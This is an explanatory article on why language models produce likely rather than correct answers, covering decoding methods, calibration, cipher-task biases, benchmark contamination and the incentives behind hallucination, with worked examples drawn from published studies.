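# Why AI models give likely answers instead of correct ones, and how to check them

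## In what sense does a language model give the most probable answer?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text and writes by choosing one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models. People who teach others to use these chatbots often explain the chatbots' mistakes by saying that the AI returns the most probable answer, which is not always the right one.

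Versions of that sentence appear in both military and legal writing. William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, told officers that model outputs are not answers but "probabilistic pattern responses". In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, described the models as "optimized for the most likely and 'idealized' responses" and worried that this discourages experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that catch rare exceptions. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), tells judges in England and Wales that a chatbot's output is what the model predicts to be "the most likely combination of words", which is "not necessarily the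 most accurate answer".

The judges' version is the most exact because it attaches the probability to words. A model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and likely text can be false. The popular version is less exact because chatbots usually don't select the single most probable option, and because one answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability.

### From tokens to a reply

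A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a simplified model continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the model then assigns 0.77 to "the". This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

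Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a longer stretch: "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, write the same product for a whole reply. For a reply *s* of *T* tokens after a prompt *x*,

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that come before position *t*. This is the *sequence probability* of the reply. No factor can exceed 1, so the product never grows as the reply gets longer. A reply of a hundred tokens with 0.9 on each has a sequence probability of roughly 0.00003. Short replies therefore start with an advantage that has nothing to do with being right, and researchers who compare replies of different lengths often average over the tokens to offset it.

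The probabilities come first from *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of existing text. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game devised by the computer scientist Claude Shannon, in which one player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and the other corrects each wrong guess. In pretraining, the correction is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, and a probability of 0.88 gives a penalty of 0.13. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

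During pretraining, the "correct" token is whatever the writer of the passage wrote. If someone wrote on a web page that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the correct token there is "Sydney". The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Pretraining still produces many true answers because the text contains so many. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The training data contain many questions followed by their answers, and many mentions of Darwin, so "Charles" gets a high probability and "Darwin" gets a high probability after it.

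Later training, or *post-training*, first uses examples of instructions and good responses. It then rewards replies that people or another model prefer, or that pass an automatic check, such as whether an arithmetic answer is correct. The model still produces probabilities over tokens, but they now lean towards whatever earned reward and no longer simply describe existing text.

*Decoding* is the rule a program uses to pick a reply from the probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step and is closest to what the popular claim describes. In a January 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners do not use it with large models because it produces generic and often repetitive text. The common method is *sampling*, in which the program draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In the example above,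 it would draw the most probable token, "all", only 44% of the time.

Pure sampling has the opposite fault. Each odd token is rare, but there are so many that together they turn up often enough to produce weird sentences. *Temperature* is the usual compromise. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, τ, before converting them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly the same as greedy selection, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Other rules exclude unlikely tokens altogether, for instance by sampling only from the *k* most probable.

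Users have less control over sampling settings than they once did. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which the GPT-5 interface rejects a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1. OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A program that always returned its most probable reply would give the same reply to the same prompt each time. Another article from the Modern War Institute describes a difficulty for military testing, which is that a system may give two different answers when asked the same question twice. On an easy question, the top token may have a probability close to 1, so greedy choice and sampling will usually pick the same token. They differ more often when the probability is spread over several candidates.

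### One question and five replies

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a model spreads its probability over just five replies. The numbers are invented. The last column shows each probability squared and then rescaled so that the column adds up to 1.

| Reply | Probability | Squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.40 |
| "Canberra." | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.28 |
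| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.18 |
| "The answer is Canberra." | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.10 |
| "Melbourne." | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.04 |

"The most probable answer" could mean four things here: the most likely wording, the answer whose wordings have the highest total probability, the answer most likely to be true, or the best decision for the person who asked. The most likely wording is "Sydney.", which is wrong. But the three Canberra replies have a total probability of 0.60, which makes Canberra twice as likely as any other answer. Sampling one reply therefore gives the right city three times in five, while software that searches for the single most probable reply returns Sydney every time.

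Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make the adding-up precise. They define a function *B* that sorts replies into classes by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all land in one class. The probability of an answer *k* is then the sum over every reply *z* in its class:

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(x,z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

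Nobody can list every possible wording, so the researchers draw 50 replies to each question, sort them with a simple text rule or a second model, and count the replies in each group.

The trouble with wordings first drew attention in multiple-choice tests, where researchers commonly treated the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can give the wrong answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, with the options "USA" and "Canada", OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "USA" the higher probability. When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", which few people write, "Canada" got the higher probability. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to valid wordings that aren't on the list is unavailable to the one that is.

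As a correction, they proposed dividing the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is". An option then scores well if the question makes it much more likely, even if its wording is rare. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, object that a gain in accuracy does not show that competing wordings caused the errors. They add that the division penalises any option that is also the answer to many other questions.

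Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when wording can matter. If the total probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options on it, counting synonyms cannot change which option wins. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", only 0.10 is left over, and even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45. In the Australian example, if the list holds only "Sydney." and "Canberra.", the outside share is 0.45, far larger than the gap of 0.05, and most of it belongs to Canberra.

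The remedy for multiple-choice tests is fairly simple. Wiegreffe and colleagues printed the options in the prompt, gave two worked examples and used models trained to follow instructions. Under these conditions, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of questions on each of three test sets. An open question to a chatbot has no list of options to fix how each answer is worded, so the distinction between a wording and an answer still matters there.

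### What sharpening does

Squaring the probabilities in the table and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives an example of what Zenn and Geiping call the power distribution. In general, the probability of each whole reply is raised to a power α greater than 1 and then rescaled, which moves probability towards replies that were already likely. With α = 2, Sydney rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and Canberra's total falls from 0.60 to about 0.56. With α = 3, the two cities tie at 0.49 each. With α = 4, Sydney leads by 0.57 to 0.42, and its share approaches 1 as α grows further. The model's information about Australia is the same throughout. Sydney gains because its probability is concentrated in one wording, while Canberra's is spread across three.

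Low temperature resembles this operation but acts on one token at a time, and Zenn and Geiping prove that the two generally differ. In the Australian example, if each word is a token, the first-token probabilities are 0.35 for "The", which begins two of the Canberra replies, 0.30 for "Sydney", 0.25 for "Canberra" and 0.10 for "Melbourne". Greedy decoding picks "The", then "capital", and reaches the right city through a reply whose overall probability is only 0.20. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities, which raises Sydney only to 0.32 and Canberra's total to 0.65, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole replies lowered Canberra's total. If one of the longer replies had begun with "It's" instead of "The", greedy decoding would have picked "Sydney", so in this example a change in phrasing alone can make the answer wrong.

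Some methods do search for the most probable whole reply. Beam search keeps several partial replies at once and extends the best of them. With a single partial reply it is the same as greedy decoding, and with enough of them it finds the most probable reply. Best-of-*N* sampling draws *N* replies and returns the one with the highest sequence probability. Both methods come closer to the popular claim than ordinary sampling does, and in the Australian example both would lead to Sydney. Beam searches that keep many partial replies also have a poor reputation because their replies tend to be repetitive, and Zenn and Geiping found that increasing sequence probability does not reliably raise accuracy.

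### From the likeliest answer to the true one

Adding up the wordings made Canberra the most probable answer only because the invented numbers favoured it. A model could just as easily give Sydney a total of 0.60. The total is still a probability of text, and Holtzman and colleagues point out that language models capture what people are likely to write, which differs from what is plausible or possible. The answer most likely to be true depends on evidence about the world, and often on evidence about one particular case.

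An answer that is likely across all cases can be unlikely for a particular case. A scientific consultant in the Citizens and Technology Lab's *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026) gives the example of a building design. A model might produce a plan that would work well on a typical site but may be wrong for a site in a flood plain, because most buildings stand elsewhere and the typical plan doesn't account for floods. Dehghani's rare exceptions in intelligence work are another example.

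The flood plain example shows that a model cannot condition on a fact that nobody supplied, and that the person asking may not know that the fact matters. It does not support the consultant's much stronger conclusion, that a system unable to tell correct statements from incorrect ones can be right only "by accident". The same essay allows that a model with the building codes and the site information in its prompt might deal with the flood risk. A new fact in the prompt can change every probability that follows, because every factor in the formula for sequence probability is conditional on the prompt.

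We can test whether a model's probabilities carry information about truth by measuring its *calibration*, the match between its confidence and how often its answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues take the largest class among the sampled replies as the model's answer, and that class's share of the replies as its confidence. The model is calibrated if, among the questions where its confidence is 70%, it is right on 70%. They found that models fresh from pretraining are well calibrated in this sense when they answer directly, which suggests that these models are not right merely "by accident", though later training can break the match.

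However, calibration describes a model's confidence over a set of questions, so it doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. A model that is right on half of the questions and 50% confident on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can also be calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on some kinds of question. For example, its confidence may match its accuracy across all building sites, even though it is confident and mostly wrong about the few in flood plains.

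The best decision depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on which answer is most likely to be true. Suppose that a standard foundation suits 95 sites in 100, and that nobody has looked up this one. "The standard foundation will do" is then the answer most likely to be true, but it is still better to check the flood map before anyone pours concrete, because checking costs much less than a flooded building. Sometimes the best thing a model can do is *abstain*, which means saying "I don't know" instead of answering. But "I don't know" is also a wording, and a high probability for it doesn't show that the doubt is justified. Holtzman and colleagues note that models often give it a high probability where it is the wrong reply.

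### Accepting and rejecting

The person who reads the reply has a choice of their own, and it can go wrong in two directions.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Good use of the advice | *Under-reliance* |
| Advice is wrong | *Over-reliance* | An error caught |

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. If the Australian model samples its replies, a user who accepts them all avoids under-reliance but gets the wrong city 40% of the time, while a user who rejects them all avoids over-reliance but discards a right answer 60% of the time. To do better than either, a user needs some way to tell right replies from wrong ones.

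If a user asks again, a model that samples its replies would often answer "Sydney" one time and "Canberra" another, which shows the user that the answer is in doubt. Software that always returns the single most probable reply would answer "Sydney" every time. A wrong answer that a model repeats whenever someone asks is a *stable error*. Even a user who rejects it still has to find the right city, and may wrongly choose Melbourne.

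## Is the more probable answer usually the correct one?

In the Australian example, software that searched for the most probable reply gave the wrong city every time, but the invented numbers guaranteed that result. Zenn and Geiping tested real models and found that, across different questions, more probable replies were usually more likely to be correct. Among several replies to the same question, however, probability predicted correctness poorly, and decoding for more probable text did not reliably raise accuracy.

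### Four comparisons

Zenn and Geiping tested open models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Olmo3 families, which anyone can download and run. They used base versions, which have only been pretrained, and post-trained versions. The paper gives the number of models as 14 in one place and 12 in another, but its charts show 14. The largest have about 8 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so they are small compared with the models behind commercial chatbots.

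Each model answered up to 500 prompts from each of six test sets. MATH500 has competition mathematics problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MedQA has medical exam questions, and HumanEval has programming tasks. The researchers took abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. IFEval tests whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

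Four of the eight decoding methods act on one token at a time: low-temperature, top-*k*, top-*p* and ε-sampling. Top-*p* keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, and ε-sampling drops every token below a fixed probability. Beam search and best-of-*N* look for the single most probable reply. The last two methods draw approximately from the power distribution. One generates text in blocks and tries continuations of each block to estimate how probable the rest of the reply could be. The other keeps many partial replies at once and repeatedly copies those with high weights while dropping others.

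| What stayed the same | What varied | Did higher probability go with correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, test set, decoding method and its settings | The question | Usually, and most strongly in mathematics |
| Model, test set, decoding method | The method's settings | About as often as not |
| Model, test set | The decoding method | Not reliably |
| Model, question, decoding method and its settings | The reply, drawn 32 times | Not on average, except in mathematics |

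To compare replies across different questions, Zenn and Geiping sorted them by sequence probability, divided them into ten equal groups and calculated the share of correct replies in each. For the largest Qwen3 base model on MATH500, that share rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the probability. The correlation was weaker but still positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. Grouping makes the correlation look stronger than it is for single replies, because averaging hides the scatter. Without grouping, the correlations were less extreme, but the pattern was the same. It also held when the researchers averaged the log-probability over each reply's tokens, so the higher sequence probability of short replies probably doesn't explain it.

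The decoding method hardly affected this result. The model's accuracy mattered more. The link between probability and correctness tended to be stronger where the model got more of the test set right, so probability is least useful to a user on the tasks where the model makes the most mistakes.

IFEval was the exception. Among base models, more probable replies to its prompts were less likely to be correct, while post-trained models showed a small positive link between probability and correctness. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen too few examples of instructions in training, or may not distinguish likely text that follows the formatting rules from likely text that breaks them. For example, if a prompt asks for a paragraph about Paris without commas, a model that mainly continues text in the usual way will give a high probability to a reply that breaks the rule, because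 most paragraphs about Paris contain commas.

### Why the first result does not carry over

The result for different questions does not imply that software should pick the most probable reply to each question, as a small invented example shows. A model has produced two replies to each of six questions, and the table gives each reply's sequence probability and whether it is right.

| Question | More probable reply | Less probable reply |
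|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, right | 0.30, right |
| B | 0.50, right | 0.25, wrong |
| C | 0.40, wrong | 0.20, right |
| D | 0.10, right | 0.05, wrong |
| E | 0.08, wrong | 0.04, right |
| F | 0.06, wrong | 0.03, wrong |

The replies to A, B and C are all fairly probable, and four of the six are right. The replies to D, E and F are improbable, and only two of the six are right. Someone who saw one reply to each question would therefore have good reason to trust the probable ones more. But choosing the more probable reply to every question gives three right answers (A, B and D), and so does choosing the less probable one (A, C and E). A decoding method that always returned the more probable reply would double the probability of the text and leave accuracy at 50%.

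A plausible reason is that questions differ in difficulty. The model tends to get routine questions right, and their answers tend to use familiar wording, so probability and correctness rise together across questions. Two replies to the same question share its difficulty, so much of the difference in their probability may come from phrasing and length, as it did with "Sydney." and "The capital is Canberra."

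The measurements look much like the invented table. For each prompt, Zenn and Geiping ranked 32 replies by probability and checked whether the correct ones ranked higher. Across prompts, the correlations spread evenly on both sides of zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. The correlation was somewhat more positive on prompts that the model usually answered correctly, but it varied widely. When the researchers chose an answer by majority vote among the 32 replies, giving more probable replies more weight usually did worse than counting every vote equally. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a similar split in small models on hard science problems. Across questions, a confidence measure taken from the answer token was slightly higher for correct answers, yet majority voting made results worse on most problems.

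Moving a decoding method's settings in one direction almost always made its text more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. To compare methods, Zenn and Geiping picked each one's best setting after seeing the results and compared it with plain sampling at a temperature of 0.25. No method reliably beat that baseline across the test sets. Beam search did badly, but it was a poor test of the popular claim about the most probable answer because the software scored partial replies by their average per token, which led to long replies with low sequence probabilities.

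Zenn and Geiping describe some of these methods more favourably in their abstract on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference. They write that power sampling often gives replies that are both more likely and more correct than the baseline, while beam search and best-of-*N* often give more likely but less correct ones. The full paper supports the claim about power sampling mainly for mathematics. The researchers also trained base models on the models' own high-probability replies, which often helped on MATH500 and had mixed effects elsewhere.

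These results may not hold for larger models, or for models that write long reasoning before they answer. To limit computation, Zenn and Geiping capped replies at 3,072 tokens and mostly switched extended reasoning off. When they switched it on for Qwen3, many replies reached the cap before giving an answer.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

A wrong reply can be more probable than a right one because it resembles text that people write more often. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Embers of autoregression*, using tasks with exactly one right answer, so how common a phrase is should make no difference. (*Autoregression* means predicting each word from the words before it.) One task was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer", and the reader moves each letter back to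 recover the message.

OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of enciphered messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". The estimates of likelihood came from an older model, GPT-2. The effect also appeared in tasks without ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. When the task was to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, the figures were 83% and 2%.

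McCoy and colleagues explain the errors with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to a product:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the cipher text. The second measures how likely the message is as a piece of writing, regardless of the cipher text. Zenn and Geiping measured the quantity on the left, whereas McCoy and colleagues varied the second factor. For a reader who applies the cipher perfectly, the fit is zero for every message except the right one, so the second factor can't change the answer. A language model estimates the fit imperfectly, so several messages remain possible and the model can choose a wrong one because it is more likely as a piece of writing.

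In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence in which names "were chanted for security reasons", and it wrote that they "were changed". In the cipher, the two words differ by one letter ("punagrq" and "punatrq"). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts the fit at 0.90 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", and that "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.90 to 5, so the model chooses the wrong word. To get the sentence right, it would need to put the fit of "changed" below 0.009. If the two words were equally likely, any fit below 0.90 would be low enough. When McCoy and colleagues altered single words in likely sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely sentence more often than they gave the correct one.

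A model's tendency to favour likely text helps when the input is unclear. If a smudge covers a letter in a word, or a typist has hit the wrong key, the common word is usually the one the writer meant. The tendency does harm when the input determines the answer and that answer is unusual.

The frequency of the task also mattered. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web, and GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used them. It decoded fewer than 3% for every other shift, although the procedure is the same. The probability of the *input* had little effect on most tasks. McCoy and colleagues used short, plain prompts and note that better prompting can raise accuracy substantially. They claim only that some cases are harder than others for these models.

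### Later models

OpenAI trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, to write a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran several of the earlier tasks on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 also used more hidden tokens to reach unlikely answers.

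The effect of task frequency shrank. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. Because its scores were close to the maximum, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also decoded messages with letters shifted by 13 places better than those shifted by 12, but only when the message was not a likely sentence.

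Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar gap with made-up words when they tested GPT-4o in December 2024. They asked it to decode English words and random nonsense words. With a shift of 3, it decoded all of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% and 32%. In another version of the test, GPT-4o first had to write out a table showing which letter replaces which. Its valid tables were always correct, but with a shift of 6 it still got only 10% of the English texts and none of the nonsense texts entirely right, so it failed to apply the rule it had written out. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the enciphered forms of common words, but a general bias towards real words would produce the same gap in their test.

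In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters, with no underlying message, and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model consistently gave some shifts higher probabilities than others, and the favoured shifts differed from model to model.

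Models also favour familiar text in ordinary office work, such as copying out the text in an image. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that they sometimes corrected misspelled words they should have copied. Scrambled words added about two errors per hundred words to the output of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Telling the model to correct nothing cut that to about one, but slightly raised its error rate on documents without misspellings, from 0.29% to 0.66%.

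Familiar facts can also lead models to wrong answers. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers altered facts in database tables and asked models questions that could be answered from the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to read one cell, but it lost 10 points on questions that required more work with the tables and 19 on the hardest ones. Stronger models handled long questions better but still lost accuracy when the facts were altered. Models seem to rely on the familiar fact more often when the answer takes more steps to work out from the table. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, because each extra step makes the model's estimate of the fit less precise.

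### Fresh versions of known problems

If models depended heavily on familiar text, they should do worse whenever someone changes the numbers in a well-known problem. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they did worse on some sets of problems but not others.

They had GPT-5 turn each original problem into a small program with a template for the wording, a generator that picks new values, and an answer program that computes the solution. For a problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 away, the generator might pick 40 and 13, and the answer program would subtract 13 from 40. Each answer program first had to reproduce the known answer to the original problem. Experts then solved the 220 competition-level items without seeing the code and accepted all of them. The models answered every problem five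 times.

| Problem set | Originals | Fresh versions | Change in points | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 (US mathematics contest) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 (the same contest, a year earlier) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

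GSM8K is the most widely circulated set, but its problems are easy for these models, and changing the numbers did not affect accuracy. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the AIME contest problems but has circulated much less, and accuracy there barely changed. Only the AIME problems are both hard and widely circulated, and accuracy fell twice as far on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time. Cheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that familiarity with particular problems had raised the original scores. When Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions instead of GPT-5, accuracy again fell about twice as far on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025.

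New values can also make a problem harder, which may account for some of the drop. Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed the version with a 12-sided polygon. The octagon requires analysing up to four corners of one colour, and the larger polygon requires up to six. The model handled four correctly and went wrong at five, which could reflect a memorised solution or simply a longer calculation. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid, but in a version with a 1 × 2 grid, it treated the grid as 2 × 2. Extra work can't explain this mistake because the new grid was much smaller, but the square shape of the original grid could.

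The results on GPQA-Diamond, a selection of difficult science questions that is also well known, fit the pattern less neatly. Average accuracy was 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the rewritten versions. Cheng, Liu and colleagues leave it out of their argument because language models, not programs, validated its answers, and because the rewritten questions were still multiple-choice. Those are fair reasons, but without GPQA-Diamond the case for familiarity rests on two years of one contest. The researchers note that only the companies that hold the training data could confirm it.

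*VeRA* also measures something different from the cipher tests, because its fresh versions change the numbers in a problem and the new answers aren't odd pieces of text like a scrambled sentence. The results show that recent models can often apply a method to new values, even on hard problems, but that good scores on famous problems may overstate this ability. On the fresh AIME 2024 problems, the models were still right 70% of the time. Someone who rejected all of those answers because the problems were new would discard more than two right answers for every wrong one.

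## Why do trained models guess instead of admitting doubt?

A model that is right 70% of the time would be easier to use if it answered "I don't know" to most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, but models often give a definite answer instead. In May 2025, four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the four, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

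Researchers call a plausible but false statement a *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucinations in two stages. First, pretraining makes some false answers unavoidable in a model that imitates text well. Then, the tests developers use to compare models give more credit for guessing than for admitting doubt.

### Why pretraining produces false answers

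Models copy some falsehoods from the web, but Kalai and colleagues show that models would make errors even if every training text were true. The proof takes some work because a model can easily avoid errors, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything. Such a model would fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the training text.

The proof turns the model into a judge of whether texts are valid. Suppose all plausible texts fall into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Half of the judge's test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

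$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, compares how much of the source text lies above the threshold with how much of the model's own text does.

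Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

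The bound covers both mistakes a judge can make. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must lie on other texts below the threshold. Valid texts there can hold a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest lies on errors.

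A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and pretraining tends to produce it. If the model gave the replies above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training penalty. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors but has a large δ. If the source text always gives a date, this model puts all of its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on errors falls below zero.

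For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a figure. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once to estimate how often the next item will be new. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species so far, should expect about one in five of the next birds to be a new species. In full, with probability at least 99%,

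$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *N* is the number of examples and |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. The round figure of 20% needs a lot of data. With a million examples and δ at 0, the bound is below 8%. With 100 million it is about 18%.

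Unlike the hypothetical model that favoured Sydney, real models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in training data. References to books and articles fit the theory less well, because they usually appear in several places, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model can also be badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" instead of one, probably because models read tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

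### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it didn't learn the answer in pretraining. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

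OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

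Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is how confident a model should be before it answers. The expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) A model with a 60% chance of being right then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain.

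| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. The proposal is therefore to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess only when a wrong answer carries no penalty.

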